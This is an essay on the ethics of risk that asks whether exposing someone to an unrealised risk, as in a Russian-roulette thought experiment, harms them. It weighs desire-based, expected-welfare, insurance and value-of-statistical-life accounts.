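# Whether imposing a risk is itself a harm

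## What it means to impose a risk and to harm someone

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with actions that might hurt people, such as driving a car or prescribing a drug, even though usually nobody gets hurt. Most work in the field is about which risks people may impose on one another. Philosophers, along with lawyers who write about negligence, also disagree about a narrower question, which is whether putting someone at risk of injury harms them even if the injury never happens.

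Nearly everyone starts from a case of Russian roulette. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, sets it in a shared house and calls it Roulette. While a woman, Target, is asleep, her housemate, Shooter, comes into the room, points a gun at her and pulls the trigger. No bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. We can add that Target never finds out.

Target gets up the next morning in the same health and with the same plans, and it is hard to name anything she has lost. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) imagines playing the same game on a man who never learns of it, and finds no reason to think that she caused him a harm. Other philosophers think there is a reason, and have offered several incompatible accounts of it.

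Almost everyone in this debate thinks Shooter's act was wrong. That agreement doesn't settle two other questions, which are easily confused with whether the act was wrong. One is whether Shooter *wronged* Target, meaning that she failed in a duty she owed to Target in particular. The other is whether she *harmed* Target, meaning that she left Target worse off in some respect.

The answers can differ. Thomson thinks it was wrong to play roulette on the sleeping man, but she explains this only by saying that the risk was high and nothing in the circumstances made it permissible, without appealing to any right of his. So on her view an act can be wrong because of the risk it imposes on someone without infringing that person's rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks the victim would see more in it than that, and lists signs that the player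 has infringed a right: no amount of pleasure could justify the game, the victim or a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish the player afterwards. Smith treats these signs as evidence that could be overturned, and describes them without mentioning harm.

Cases of harm without wronging are easier to find. If you justifiably fight off an attacker, you harm him without wronging him. If the wind blows a tree down onto a sleeping person, the tree harms her, but nobody has wronged her. So even if Shooter violated Target's rights, it is an open question whether Shooter harmed Target.

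### Pure risk

Roulette is a case of *pure risk*, a risk that never turns into the feared outcome and that the person exposed never learns of. Thomson had described something similar in a 1986 essay, "Imposing Risks", where an agent repeatedly imposes a risk of an unwanted outcome and may never cause one. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, accepts the description provided that fear and disruption count as unwanted outcomes.

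If Shooter confessed at breakfast, Target might be terrified. She might buy a lock for her door, sleep at friends' houses for a while, or move out. Bowen and almost everyone else grant that these could all be harms, but they come from learning of the risk. A housemate who made the whole story up could cause the same terror and lead her to buy the same lock, even with no gun in the house. The dispute is about what Finkelstein called the *risk harm*, which is the harm (if there is any) of being exposed to a risk, whatever happens afterwards. The *outcome harm* is the injury or death that follows if the risked event happens.

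The question also arises in cases less lurid than Shooter's roulette. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) begins with Beth, who swerves while driving home after drinking too much and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who has no idea she is there. This is also pure risk, and cases like it must happen every night. Writers differ on which cases they want to cover. Oberdiek uses "risk imposition" for inadvertent cases as well as intentional ones. Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) covers only risks that someone imposes intentionally, with the further aim of doing harm, on a person who has not consented. She chooses these because they seem most likely to be harmful, which is reasonable, but showing that they are harmful would not automatically show that Beth harmed Adam.

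Philosophers often use Russian roulette as an example partly because its risk is easy to quantify. The harm is death, and its probability is the number of bullets divided by the number of chambers. Thomson contrasts it with a case in which a man clears his land by throwing a log onto the highway, and a walker sees the log in time. Had the walker tripped, he might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm, or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose probability one could state.

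The word "risk" has several ordinary and technical senses. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five, including an unwanted event and the cause of such an event. Here it means the probability that a harm will occur. Philosophers differ over which kind of probability they mean. *Evidence-relative risk*, the notion Oberdiek uses, is the probability of harm that a reasonable person's evidence supports. *Objective risk* is a probability fixed by facts in the world, whatever anyone believes. Writers on this topic usually explain it by relative frequency. For example, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing tails because the share of tails approaches one half as the tosses go on. Placani takes a hybrid position, in which frequencies are the base and a community's values help settle which increases in probability are large enough to count. With one bullet, six chambers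 and a fair spin, both kinds of risk in Roulette are one in six. If Shooter had loaded a blank by an honest mistake, the evidence-relative risk would still be one in six, but the objective risk would be zero. Rowe, in particular, presses those who believe in risk harm on which kind of risk the argument needs.

### Two accounts of harm

To say whether Target has suffered a harm, one needs some idea of what a harm is, and the debate mostly uses two.

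On the *comparative account of harm*, an event harms you if you are worse off, all things considered, than you would have been without it. Bowen adopts this account and reads "worse off" as having a lower level of well-being. Put as a formula, an event harms someone when

well-being without the event − well-being with the event > 0.

The formula doesn't require an agent or a victim who is a person, so a tree that falls on Bowen's dog harms the dog. The account is also morally neutral, because it treats justified and unjustified blows alike. Many philosophers want this neutrality. In *Harm*, Rabenberg follows Ben Bradley in endorsing, as one of the tests for any theory of harm, that it should not presuppose that harming is wrong.

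In Roulette, the comparison is between Target's life after the trigger pull and the life she would have had if Shooter had stayed in her own room. As far as anyone can tell, the two lives match hour for hour. If well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, Target is equally well off in both and was not harmed. She was harmed only if well-being includes something that the exposure itself lowers, even for someone who is asleep and never hears of it. Satisfied desires or open options might be such things. Bowen separates the *measure* of harm (what one compares with what) from its *currency* (what one counts in making the comparison), and on this account nearly all the disagreement about Roulette is about currency.

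The other account comes from Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law whose work on the limits of the criminal law is the starting point for much of this literature. On this view a harm is a *setback to an interest*, meaning damage to something in which a person has a legitimate stake. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explains that a person has a stake in something when she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He sorts interests into two groups. *Welfare interests* are interests in what a person needs whatever her goals are, such as health and enough money. *Ulterior interests* are interests in the goals themselves, and his examples include writing a book, raising a family and building a dream house.

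Wanting something, even badly, does not create an interest in it. Feinberg's example is a football fan who has placed no bet. He may long for his team to win and be miserable when it loses, without being harmed. A passing wish to go to the cinema does not create an interest either. People also have welfare interests in things they may not want, such as health, which is good even for someone who doesn't care about it. Even if Target would hate to be shot at, then, that alone does not show that Shooter harmed Target, because Target must also have a stake in not being shot at.

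Which of Target's interests, then, did Shooter set back in Roulette? Target stayed alive and healthy, so it was not her interest in life or health, the two obvious candidates. Those who say that Shooter harmed her have to name another interest, one that is set back at the moment of exposure whether or not the gun fires. Rowe says that Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani all accept Feinberg's account and try to name such an interest.

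The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, sets out Feinberg's full conditions for harming someone, which include a comparison with how the victim would have fared otherwise. They also require that the harmer was at fault and violated the victim's right. Perry drops those two requirements. He argues that fault may well be necessary for blame or legal liability, but that someone who damages another person's interests has harmed them whether or not he was at fault. This correction is sensible, because if harming someone included wronging her, we could not establish that she had been harmed from the facts about her interests alone, and would also have to settle whether her rights had been violated.

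Perry also discusses a case in which the accounts give different results. A taxi driver negligently hits another car on the way to the airport. His passenger breaks a leg and misses his flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. All things considered, the passenger is far better off than he would have been with a careful driver, so on the comparative account the driver did not harm him. Perry takes the common-sense view that the driver did harm him, because he has a broken leg. He thinks that a person's interests do not add up to one overall interest, and that one should identify harm by comparing the state of a particular interest before and after the event.

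This account leaves a little more room for risk harm than the comparative account does. Someone who thinks risk is a harm could concede that Target's life as a whole goes no worse and still maintain that one part of it was damaged. But Perry himself denies that risk is a harm, and Rowe reaches the same conclusion while arguing on Feinberg's terms. Neither account settles by itself whether risk is a harm. On both, someone who claims that it is must identify a good that Target loses when the trigger is pulled and explain how she loses it while she is asleep.

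### What depends on the answer

Bowen argues that even if everyone agrees Shooter acted wrongly, it matters whether we call the act a harm, because moral and legal theory already rely heavily on the concept of harm. He identifies three roles it plays.

One use of the concept of harm is to justify coercion. For John Stuart Mill, the state may restrict someone's conduct only if that conduct would have harmed others. Feinberg makes the weaker claim that preventing harm to others is always a reason in favour of a law. If pure risk is harmful, either principle directly explains why the police may stop Shooter. If it isn't, a follower of Mill needs another justification, perhaps that a general practice of bedroom roulette would kill people.

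Harm also determines how *stringent* a right is, meaning how much it takes to override it. Your right not to be tortured is more stringent than your right not to be slapped, and the natural explanation is that torture would be much worse for you. Thomson turns this into the principle that the worse someone makes things for you by ignoring your claim, the more stringent the claim is. Target's right that Shooter not play roulette with her seems very stringent, but if the game made nothing worse for her, the principle gives no basis for that stringency.

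The third job concerns self-defence and the defence of others. Most theories permit defensive force only when the harm it does is proportionate to the harm it averts. Suppose a visitor tackles Shooter in the doorway and breaks her wrist, but the chamber would have come up empty. If pure risk is not a harm, the visitor averted no harm, so breaking her wrist was disproportionate. It would also follow, even more implausibly, that Shooter keeps her right not to be hurt and might be entitled to fight back.

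Some of the difficulty comes from judging the case *ex post*, with the outcome known. *Ex ante*, before the outcome is known, the visitor faces a one-in-six chance of a killing. A theory can permit her to act by weighing the harm she could reasonably expect, without calling the risk itself a harm. Bowen concedes that many such replies are available in all three areas. He claims only that theorising would be easier if risk were harmful, which is not evidence that risk is harmful.

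Rowe adds that many people think wrongdoers owe compensation only to those they have harmed. Tort law, the part of private law under which people sue for injuries, broadly follows this view. In *Negligence Without Harm* (2022), Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry describe and then attack the traditional rule that a person exposed to a risk, however unreasonable, has no claim in negligence without actual harm. If exposure is itself a harm, Beth may owe Adam compensation for the near miss, and a very large number of other people owe each other compensation too. Rowe mentions one way around this, David McCarthy's argument that people can owe compensation for risks they impose even when they harm nobody. If he is right, the law could compensate Adam without settling what a harm is.

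### The positions

Rowe uses *risk harm thesis* for the claim that imposing a risk of harm can itself be a harm. This is a modest claim, since one good example would establish it. Bowen therefore also asks whether being harmful is what makes risk matter morally, and he thinks it isn't, even if the thesis is true of a few cases.

Those who accept the thesis disagree about what the exposed person loses. Oberdiek argues that she loses safe options, and with them some of her autonomy. Seth Lazar and Stephen John appeal to security, and Placani to dignity. According to the survey of positions in Maheshwari's *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (2024), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit treat exposure as a disadvantage because of its effect on a person's future functioning, which is close to treating it as a present loss.

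On the opposing *ex post view*, only the bad outcome and the effects of knowing about a risk can harm. Rowe, Stephen Perry and Bowen argue that pure risk does no harm, and Thomson's remark about the sleeping man suggests the same. Bowen lists Matthew Adler among the believers in risk harm, but that needs qualification, because Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime if torts and crimes require harm.

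Someone who denies that the risk itself harmed Target can still think Shooter acted wrongly. Bowen thinks she violated Target's right to be safe from harm that could easily have happened, while Maheshwari thinks risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong.

*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) makes the most direct case that imposing a risk is itself a harm. People prefer not to be put at risk, and Shooter frustrated Target's preference while Target slept.

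## Risk as the frustration of a desire to be safe

In Feinberg's example, a football fan badly wants his team to win but has no stake in the result, so Finkelstein must show more than that people dislike danger. Her first premise is that people prefer not to bear unwanted risks of injury. The second is that their interest in avoiding such risks is legitimate, which Feinberg requires before a setback counts as a harm. The third is that whoever thwarts that interest lowers their baseline welfare, which is how well their lives are going before anyone knows whether an injury will follow. If all three are true, Shooter made Target worse off simply by exposing her to the risk.

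The premise about legitimate interests needs more support when the interest is safety. Rowe observes that defenders of the risk harm thesis apply it to welfare interests such as health. Target can't write a book or raise a family if she is dead, but this shows only that she has a welfare interest in staying alive, which Shooter left intact. Finkelstein's argument requires a further interest in not being at risk of dying, and people's preferences are supposed to show that they have one.

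*Preferences and Rational Choice* (Adler, Finkelstein and Huang 2003), the introduction to the symposium where Finkelstein's article appeared, explains her conclusion by comparing two people who both come through unhurt, only one of whom faced a substantial risk of physical harm. On Finkelstein's view, the one who faced the risk is worse off. She thinks that a person likewise gains from having a chance of some benefit, even if the benefit never arrives. The holder of a losing lottery ticket would then be better off than someone who never had a ticket. This is harder to believe than the claim about danger, but it is a fair test of that claim, because if the losing ticket did its owner no good, it isn't obvious why the empty chamber did Target any harm.

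Both claims appear to conflict with the standard economic model of choice. In that model, the utility of a choice is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Just before the trigger pull, Target's prospects are therefore worth

1/6 × u(killed) + 5/6 × u(unhurt),

which is less than u(unhurt). Once the hammer falls on an empty chamber, though, she has u(unhurt), exactly what she would have had if Shooter had stayed in her own room. Finkelstein's claim, in preference terms, is that exposure to risk is an undesirable feature of the outcome itself. Target would then end up with

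u(unhurt) − r,

where r is a positive number standing for the cost of having been at risk. (If the gun had fired, Finkelstein thinks the death would have absorbed this cost.)

Such a preference is coherent. *What is risk aversion?*, a work in decision theory, develops a framework in which people's utilities can depend on chances as well as on ordinary outcomes. In that framework, someone can mind having had a one-in-six chance of dying in addition to minding death. The framework allows for r, but Finkelstein still has to show that r is greater than zero for people like Target and that it measures a loss of well-being.

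Target's being asleep matters less than one might expect, because according to the *desire theory* of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and she can fail to get it without noticing. Philosophers who believe that events after someone's death can harm her often rely on this. If a woman wanted her letters burned and her executor publishes them after her death, she didn't get what she wanted, although she will never know. Bowen, who calls Finkelstein's proposal the Desire Explanation, counts as someone's actual desires roughly those she would report if asked, so Target doesn't have to be thinking about guns at the time. He adds that the proposal only requires desires to be one of the things that matter for well-being.

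### Actual desires and informed desires

People often want what is bad for them. In one of Bowen's cases, someone wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If well-being depends on his *actual desires*, the pie makes his life go better, which seems wrong. Many desire theorists therefore count only *informed desires*, meaning those he would have if he knew all the facts other than facts about value.

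Adler, Stephen Perry and Oberdiek turn this choice into a dilemma for Finkelstein. Perry objects to counting actual desires because people can prefer almost anything, including a risky situation to a safe one, so exposing someone to a risk may not frustrate any desire of hers. Oberdiek thinks the actual desire theory fails anyway, because people can prefer things that are bad for them out of ignorance.

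Now suppose informed desires count. A fully informed Target would know where the bullet is. If it is in line with the barrel, she faces being killed, not just a risk of it. If it isn't, she has no reason to mind the trigger pull. Oberdiek says that "risk just disappears" from this omniscient standpoint.

A student essay in *Lex Loci 2013* reports a version of the objection in which Perry appeals to determinism. In a deterministic universe, someone with full information could tell from the start which cases of exposure will end in injury, leaving no separate category of risk harm. According to the essay, Finkelstein answers that this matters only if outcome harms alone deserve compensation. That answer does little to support her position, because she and Perry disagree about whether there is any other harm to compensate.

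Bowen eventually rejects the Desire Explanation, but he thinks it survives this dilemma. He replies to Perry that a theory based on desires naturally implies that a risk doesn't harm someone who doesn't mind it, and that many of its supporters like it for that reason. He adds that getting the pie could be good for the eater in one respect but bad for him overall, since the allergic reaction will frustrate many of his other desires. Bowen compares two people who eat the pie and fall ill, only one of whom wanted it. The one who didn't want it seems worse off. In a footnote he doubts that this works in every case. Someone may choose a painful option purely because he mistakenly believes it is the painless one, and it is hard to say which of his desires he has satisfied.

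To deal with informed desires, Bowen changes the allergy so that it strikes only half the time. The eater could then know that he has the allergy and how often it strikes, but not whether it will strike today, so he would be informed *ex ante* but not *ex post*. Risk vanishes only if he is informed *ex post*. Target could likewise know that there is one bullet, six chambers and a fair spin without knowing where the cylinder stopped, and she would presumably want Shooter to put the gun down.

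If determinism is true, a person who knew every fact before the event could work out the result, so Bowen suggests counting the desires of someone who is reasonably, rather than fully, informed. Oberdiek had already conceded that an account of "sufficiently informed" preferences might leave some room for risk.

Stopping there seems a little convenient, though. Desire theorists added information to correct people's mistakes about their own good, and the bullet's position matters to Target's good at least as much as the allergy matters to the eater's. A theory that supplies every other relevant fact needs a reason to leave out the bullet's position, beyond the wish to count risk as a harm. Finkelstein is probably better off relying on actual desires and accepting some odd verdicts in cases like the pie.

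### Wanting safety in order not to get hurt

Bowen's own objection applies whether actual or informed desires count. He borrows a case from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski there. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so the snow seems to have done him no good. His desire for snow was *derivative*, meaning that he wanted it only for the sake of something else. On this view, only *non-derivative* desires, for things wanted for their own sake, bear directly on how well a life goes.

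Another case, adapted from Derek Parfit, shows the problem with counting derivative desires as well. A man wants the last apple on a tree. In one world he can reach up and take it. In the other the apple is too high, so he also wants a ladder, and he finds one nearby. He eats the apple in both worlds, but in the second he has satisfied two desires instead of one. If both counted, his life would go better because the apple was out of reach, which is absurd.

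Target presumably wants not to be at risk because she doesn't want to get shot, and nobody shot her. Her case is the reverse of Dan's, since he got the snow but did not ski, while she lost her safety but was not injured. A closer parallel would be a day when no snow falls but Dan skis happily on machine-made snow. His desire for snowfall is unmet, but it is hard to see how that harms him. If the same is true of Target's desire for safety, r is zero.

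People's ordinary explanations fit this view. Maheshwari notes that the natural explanation of why it was wrong for Bill to play Russian roulette with the sleeping Joe is that he could have killed Joe. She is explaining why the act was wrong, not what Joe wants, but most people would give much the same answer if asked why they wouldn't like to be in Joe's place.

For anyone still unconvinced, Bowen describes a woman called Bloggs who is indifferent between suffering a particular injury and escaping it, because she would receive exactly enough compensation to make up for it. The compensation also covers any anxiety and allows for her aversion to risk. Yet Bloggs still wants not to be at risk of the injury. Bowen finds this desire very odd, and thinks the best explanation of its oddness is that people normally want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, and Bloggs has no desire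 to avoid the injury.

The case is persuasive about bruises and broken wrists, but less so about Roulette, since no payment could leave Target indifferent to being killed. Bowen also can't dismiss Bloggs's desire just because it is odd, since he told Perry that a desire theory accepts people's desires as they are, and such a theory has to count strange ones too. The Bloggs case therefore shows at most that few people want safety for its own sake, and Bowen's argument doesn't require that nobody does.

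### Wanting safety for its own sake

Imagine a choice between two lives that contain the same joys and illnesses and feel the same from the inside. In one, you unknowingly live for ten years above a gas main that could explode but never does. Many people would choose the other life. Neither life contains an explosion, so the choice looks like a preference for safety itself.

This is weak evidence. It is difficult to imagine the gas main while keeping in mind that it will never explode, and people might be using the risk only to break a tie. Their reactions in hindsight are a better test. A woman who learns that there used to be a faulty gas main under her childhood home will probably shudder and feel relieved. If she learns that her late husband was unfaithful for years, she may feel that her marriage was worse than she thought, even though she never suspected anything. People tend to react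 in this second way when they have lost something they wanted for its own sake, but not usually when they learn about the gas main.

Target may well want something else for its own sake, namely that her housemate not gamble with her life. Shooter certainly frustrated that desire. But the desire is about how Shooter treats her, and an equally dangerous gas main would not frustrate it. Shooter would also have frustrated it if she had mistaken an inert dummy round for a live one, even though the objective risk would have been zero. Such a harm would be real, but it would be distinct from the harm of being at risk.

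Even if some people do want safety for its own sake, the Desire Explanation implies that Shooter harms them but not someone who merely wants not to get shot. Bowen finds this difference very counterintuitive. It also means that harm can't be what makes risk matter morally, because playing roulette with the second kind of person plainly matters too. One could reply that under ideal conditions everyone would want safety for its own sake. Bowen answers that this is circular. If people would want safety because they think risk matters morally, that desire can't explain why risk matters.

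None of this refutes the risk harm thesis, but it does leave Finkelstein with far fewer examples than she wanted.

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, also rejects the preference account. She distinguishes the claim that risk harms people through its consequences, such as distress, from the claim that being at risk is in itself a loss of well-being. Finkelstein needs the second claim, and Maheshwari argues that neither frustrated preferences nor lost autonomy can support it. She accepts that risk sometimes harms people through its consequences, but only in a narrow range of cases. Target never finds out about the risk and so doesn't suffer distress.

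Yan Kai Zhou defends the desire-based view. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), treats a risk as simply the probability of an event, and argues that exposure to an unwanted risk of harm can by itself harm people. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) concedes that this "subjectivist" account is widely unpopular, and treats the claim that risk harm does not exist as arguably the most formidable objection to it.

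The word "unwanted" resolves Perry's complaint, since it excludes people who don't mind the risk. It doesn't resolve Bowen's, because a risk can be unwanted solely because the person wants to avoid injury. A defender could try counting each chain of desires once, so that wanting the ladder adds nothing to wanting the apple. That would solve the apple case but not the case of Dan, who got the snow and no skiing, and Dan's case is the one that resembles Target's.

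Zhou also measures harm differently from Bowen. The thesis uses a *historical baseline*, on which people suffer harm if and only if they are worse off than they were before. This seems to work well enough in Roulette, where Target was safe before Shooter came in and unsafe while the gun was pointing at her. But a child born beside a leaking chemical plant was never any safer, so on this baseline the constant exposure doesn't seem to harm her. The comparative account avoids this problem because it compares her life with the one she would have had without the leak.

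### People who do not mind risk, and infants

The desire-based view gives a sensible answer for a keen skydiver. She knows the dangers and would rather jump than stay on the ground, so the risk does not, on balance, frustrate her desires. The view is less attractive for a miner who has worked underground so long that he no longer cares about the state of the roof, because it implies that his employer could reduce the harm to him by waiting for him to get used to the danger.

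Finkelstein could appeal to Feinberg, who holds that people have welfare interests even in things they don't want. The bad roof could then set back the miner's interest in safety whether or not he minds it. But this argument no longer relies on the miner's preferences, so Finkelstein would have to explain in some other way why people have an interest in safety over and above their interest in not getting hurt.

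The problem is worse with infants. A baby wants milk and warmth, but has no desires about probabilities, and there is no answer to what she would say if asked. Bowen uses infants to object to the view that risk harms people by reducing their autonomy, and a similar objection applies to the desire-based view. Asking what the baby would want if she understood guns and odds means imagining a much older person and consulting her desires instead. Frustrating the parents' desires would harm the parents, not the baby. If Shooter had played roulette with a sleeping baby instead of with Target, the desire-based view would give no reason to think that the risk itself harmed the baby.

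## Risk as a present cost: expected welfare, insurance and willingness to pay

Anyone who knows the odds can work out how a game of roulette affects a baby's prospects, even though she has no preferences about probabilities and may be asleep. This suggests another defence of the risk harm thesis. If a risk has a price before anyone knows the outcome, perhaps the person exposed to it has already lost something worth that price.

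Three common ways to price a risk are to calculate how much it lowers the expected welfare of the person exposed to it, to ask what an insurer would charge to take it over, and to find out what people pay to avoid similar risks.

### Expected welfare

*Expected welfare* is the average of a person's possible levels of well-being, each weighted by its probability. If a situation could leave her at levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, her expected welfare is

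p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ.

Suppose the rest of Target's life will contain 60 units of well-being if she survives the night and none if she doesn't. While Shooter stays in her own room, Target's expected welfare is 60 (ignoring other dangers). Once Shooter has spun the cylinder and pointed the gun, it falls to 5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 0 = 50. Bowen makes a similar calculation for the sake of argument, assigning 50 to a one-in-two chance of a harm of 100 and 25 to a one-in-four chance.

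On these numbers, Shooter lowered Target's expected welfare by 10. To conclude that she harmed Target, we must also assume that when someone's expected welfare falls, her welfare falls too. That assumption is far from obvious. If there is an even chance of 20 millimetres of rain tomorrow or none, the expected rainfall is 10 millimetres, but the actual rainfall will not be 10 millimetres. Similarly, Target was going to have either 60 units of welfare or none, and she never had a life worth 50.

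Raising people's expected welfare is easily confused with making them better off. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) writes that reducing risks of premature death "provides welfare increases" to the people affected. It then adds that such policies don't assure anyone of escaping a premature death and only make one slightly less likely. The loose wording is harmless for the agency's purposes, because it has to decide before anyone knows who would have fallen ill, and expected welfare is a sensible guide to that decision. The wording matters only if someone asks, years later, whether a particular person who stayed healthy was worse off because of the pollution.

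Another problem for the premise is that Target's expected welfare goes back up to 60 when the hammer falls on an empty chamber. If the drop was a harm, the recovery looks like a benefit of the same size, which would leave her even. A defender could answer that a minute of pain still counts after it stops. But pain is worse the longer it lasts, and Shooter pointed the gun for only a few seconds. If the harm is a few seconds of slightly lower well-being, it is smaller than the harm of a mosquito bite. The defender could instead count the full 10 units however short the danger was, but the comparison with pain doesn't explain why they should all count.

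Expected welfare also depends on whose information is used. Shooter loaded the gun and should put the chance of a shot at one in six. Target has no reason to think she is in more danger than on any other night, so her expected welfare, relative to her own evidence, did not change. A defender can avoid this problem by insisting on objective risk, which is the same for everybody. But on the relative-frequency reading, objective risk is a fact about how a long series of such games would turn out, and Target was in only one of them.

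### What an insurer would charge

Prices are easier to follow when the possible loss is financial. Suppose a shopkeeper's total wealth is $100,000. Her neighbour fills the shed against her wall with fireworks, which creates a 25% chance of a fire that would cost her $64,000.

The *fair premium* for insuring her is the expected loss, 0.25 × 64 = 16. An insurer that covered a thousand such shops at this price would collect 16,000 and expect to pay out the same amount, for 250 fires at 64 each. It would have nothing left to pay its staff, so real insurers charge more than the fair premium. People still buy the policies because most people are *risk-averse*, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists usually represent this by assuming that each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before.

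A simple way to do that is to let utility equal the square root of wealth. The shopkeeper will have 100 if there is no fire and 36 if there is one, so her expected utility is

0.75 × √100 + 0.25 × √36 = 7.5 + 1.5 = 9.

A sure 81 would give her the same utility, since √81 = 9. She would therefore pay up to 100 − 81 = 19 to be rid of the risk. The expected loss accounts for 16 of that, and the other 3 is her *risk premium*, the extra she would pay not to bear the risk herself. If an insurer can cover its costs by charging 17 or 18, both she and the insurer gain.

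Before anyone knows whether there will be a fire, it is worth spending up to 19 to get rid of the fireworks. But if there is no fire and the neighbour eventually sells them all, the uninsured shopkeeper still has 100 and a utility of 10, as if the shed had been empty. Among a thousand uninsured shopkeepers in her position, about 250 lose 64, about 750 lose nothing, and none loses 16 or 19.

The extra 3 that she would pay to avoid bearing the risk is also a price for what would happen in a fire. It arises because, when utility is the square root of wealth, large losses hurt more than in proportion to their size. Nothing in the calculation represents the unpleasantness of being at risk. The 3 is therefore no better a candidate for a harm than the rest of the payment, since without a fire she never suffers the loss it is based on.

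Market prices can measure losses that the owner doesn't notice. If a man keeps a lost masterpiece in his attic, thinking it worthless, and a burglar takes it, he loses a fortune, although he would never have paid to insure it. So the fact that an unaware victim buys no insurance doesn't by itself show that she loses nothing. But the man has lost a painting, and its price measures how much that loss matters. In the shopkeeper's case, we have a price for insurance but haven't yet identified a loss for it to measure.

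Vincent (2005), in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, distinguishes the likely cost of a loss from the cost of a likely loss. A worker with a crushed hand already has a loss, and a court has to estimate what living with it will cost him. Someone who has breathed asbestos but is still well has only a likely loss. Vincent is replying to Glen Robinson, who proposed that people exposed to toxic substances should recover damages equal to the value of the risk. Robinson points out that lump-sum awards already include future costs that may never arise. Vincent answers that those costs would result from an injury the plaintiff already has. Robinson would also award damages only while the danger continues, so the claim disappears once everyone knows the harm isn't coming. That would be strange if exposure were a loss already suffered.

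Suppose the shopkeeper in the fireworks case never hears of the danger, but her insurer's inspector notices the shed and adds 17 to her next bill, which she pays without asking why. She is 17 poorer because of her neighbour. But she would have lost the same amount if the inspector had mistaken candles for fireworks, and nothing if he had missed the fireworks. Maheshwari, who accepts that a risk can harm people through its consequences, could count the higher bill as such a harm. The bill doesn't show that the fireworks harmed the shopkeeper simply by being dangerous.

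### What people pay to be safer

Insurance is a poor guide to the price of a risk of death, because a life insurance policy pays the heirs and does nothing to restore the person who died. Economists look instead at what people will pay beforehand to make dying less likely. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the method with a group of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to reduce their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. A reduction of that size would prevent one death in the group on average, and together they would pay $10 million for it. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in her risk gives the same result:

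$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

Economists call this figure the *value of a statistical life*. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and the EPA once proposed dropping the name because it makes people think of a choice between paying and dying.

According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), analysts in the 1960s and 1970s valued a life saved at the victim's expected earnings, which most people thought too low. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the modern approach, which treats a lower chance of dying as something a consumer might choose to buy.

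Since nobody sells safety on its own, economists have to infer its price. Most of the evidence comes from wages. Researchers compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs, allow for other differences between the jobs, and calculate how much extra employers have to offer for each additional unit of risk. Others study purchases such as safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors, or ask people in surveys what they would pay for more safety.

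All these methods have weaknesses, which the Department of Transportation largely acknowledges. A cyclist may choose a helmet partly for its looks, and may have been willing to pay more than its price. Workers may misjudge how dangerous their jobs are. Survey answers are hypothetical, and the amounts people state often don't rise in proportion to the risk. When the department revised its figure in 2013, it found 15 wage studies that used a complete census of US workplace deaths. It set aside six, including one with an estimate of $36 million in 2012 dollars, and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million.

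The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, puts the current value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, after adjustments for inflation and rising incomes. At that rate, avoiding a 1-in-100,000 chance of death is worth $142. The survey *Value of Statistical Life* reports that the EPA has used $11.2 million, with a 90% confidence interval from $1.8 million to $26.9 million, which is a very wide range for a figure used to decide whether regulations go ahead. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the EPA decided in January 2026 to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits.

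These figures don't measure how much Shooter harmed Target. One-sixth of $14.2 million is about $2.4 million, which is more than most people could pay for anything. The Department of Transportation warns that the amount people will pay stops rising in proportion to risk once it takes up a large part of their income, so its figure doesn't apply to risks as large as this one. The method is designed for small risks spread over many people, such as those from traffic and pollution.

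Even for small risks, the amount people will pay to avoid a risk may reflect more than the risk itself. The EPA notes that people will pay more to avoid a risk of cancer than an equal risk of accidental death, partly because of the long illness and perhaps partly because of dread. Someone who never learns that she was exposed feels no dread, so a price that includes it would overstate her loss. Using wages to price risk raises a related problem, since wages respond to the dangers that workers know about or imagine.

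A more serious objection is that poorer people pay less to avoid the same risk. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates that within the United States a 10% rise in income goes with a rise of 5% to 7% in the value of a statistical life. The average value is $107,000 in the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million in the richest. If the price of a risk measured the harm of bearing it, the same risk of death would harm someone in a poor country about one-sixtieth as much as someone in a rich country, which hardly anyone would accept.

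In the United States, the Department of Transportation and the EPA avoid this result by using one value for everybody, whatever their income. This seems right as policy, but it means that the official figure no longer reflects what each person would pay. Under its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the Department of Transportation does raise the figure as the country gets richer. If the figure measured harm, the same danger on the same road would have harmed a driver more in 2025 than in 2012, even after adjusting for inflation.

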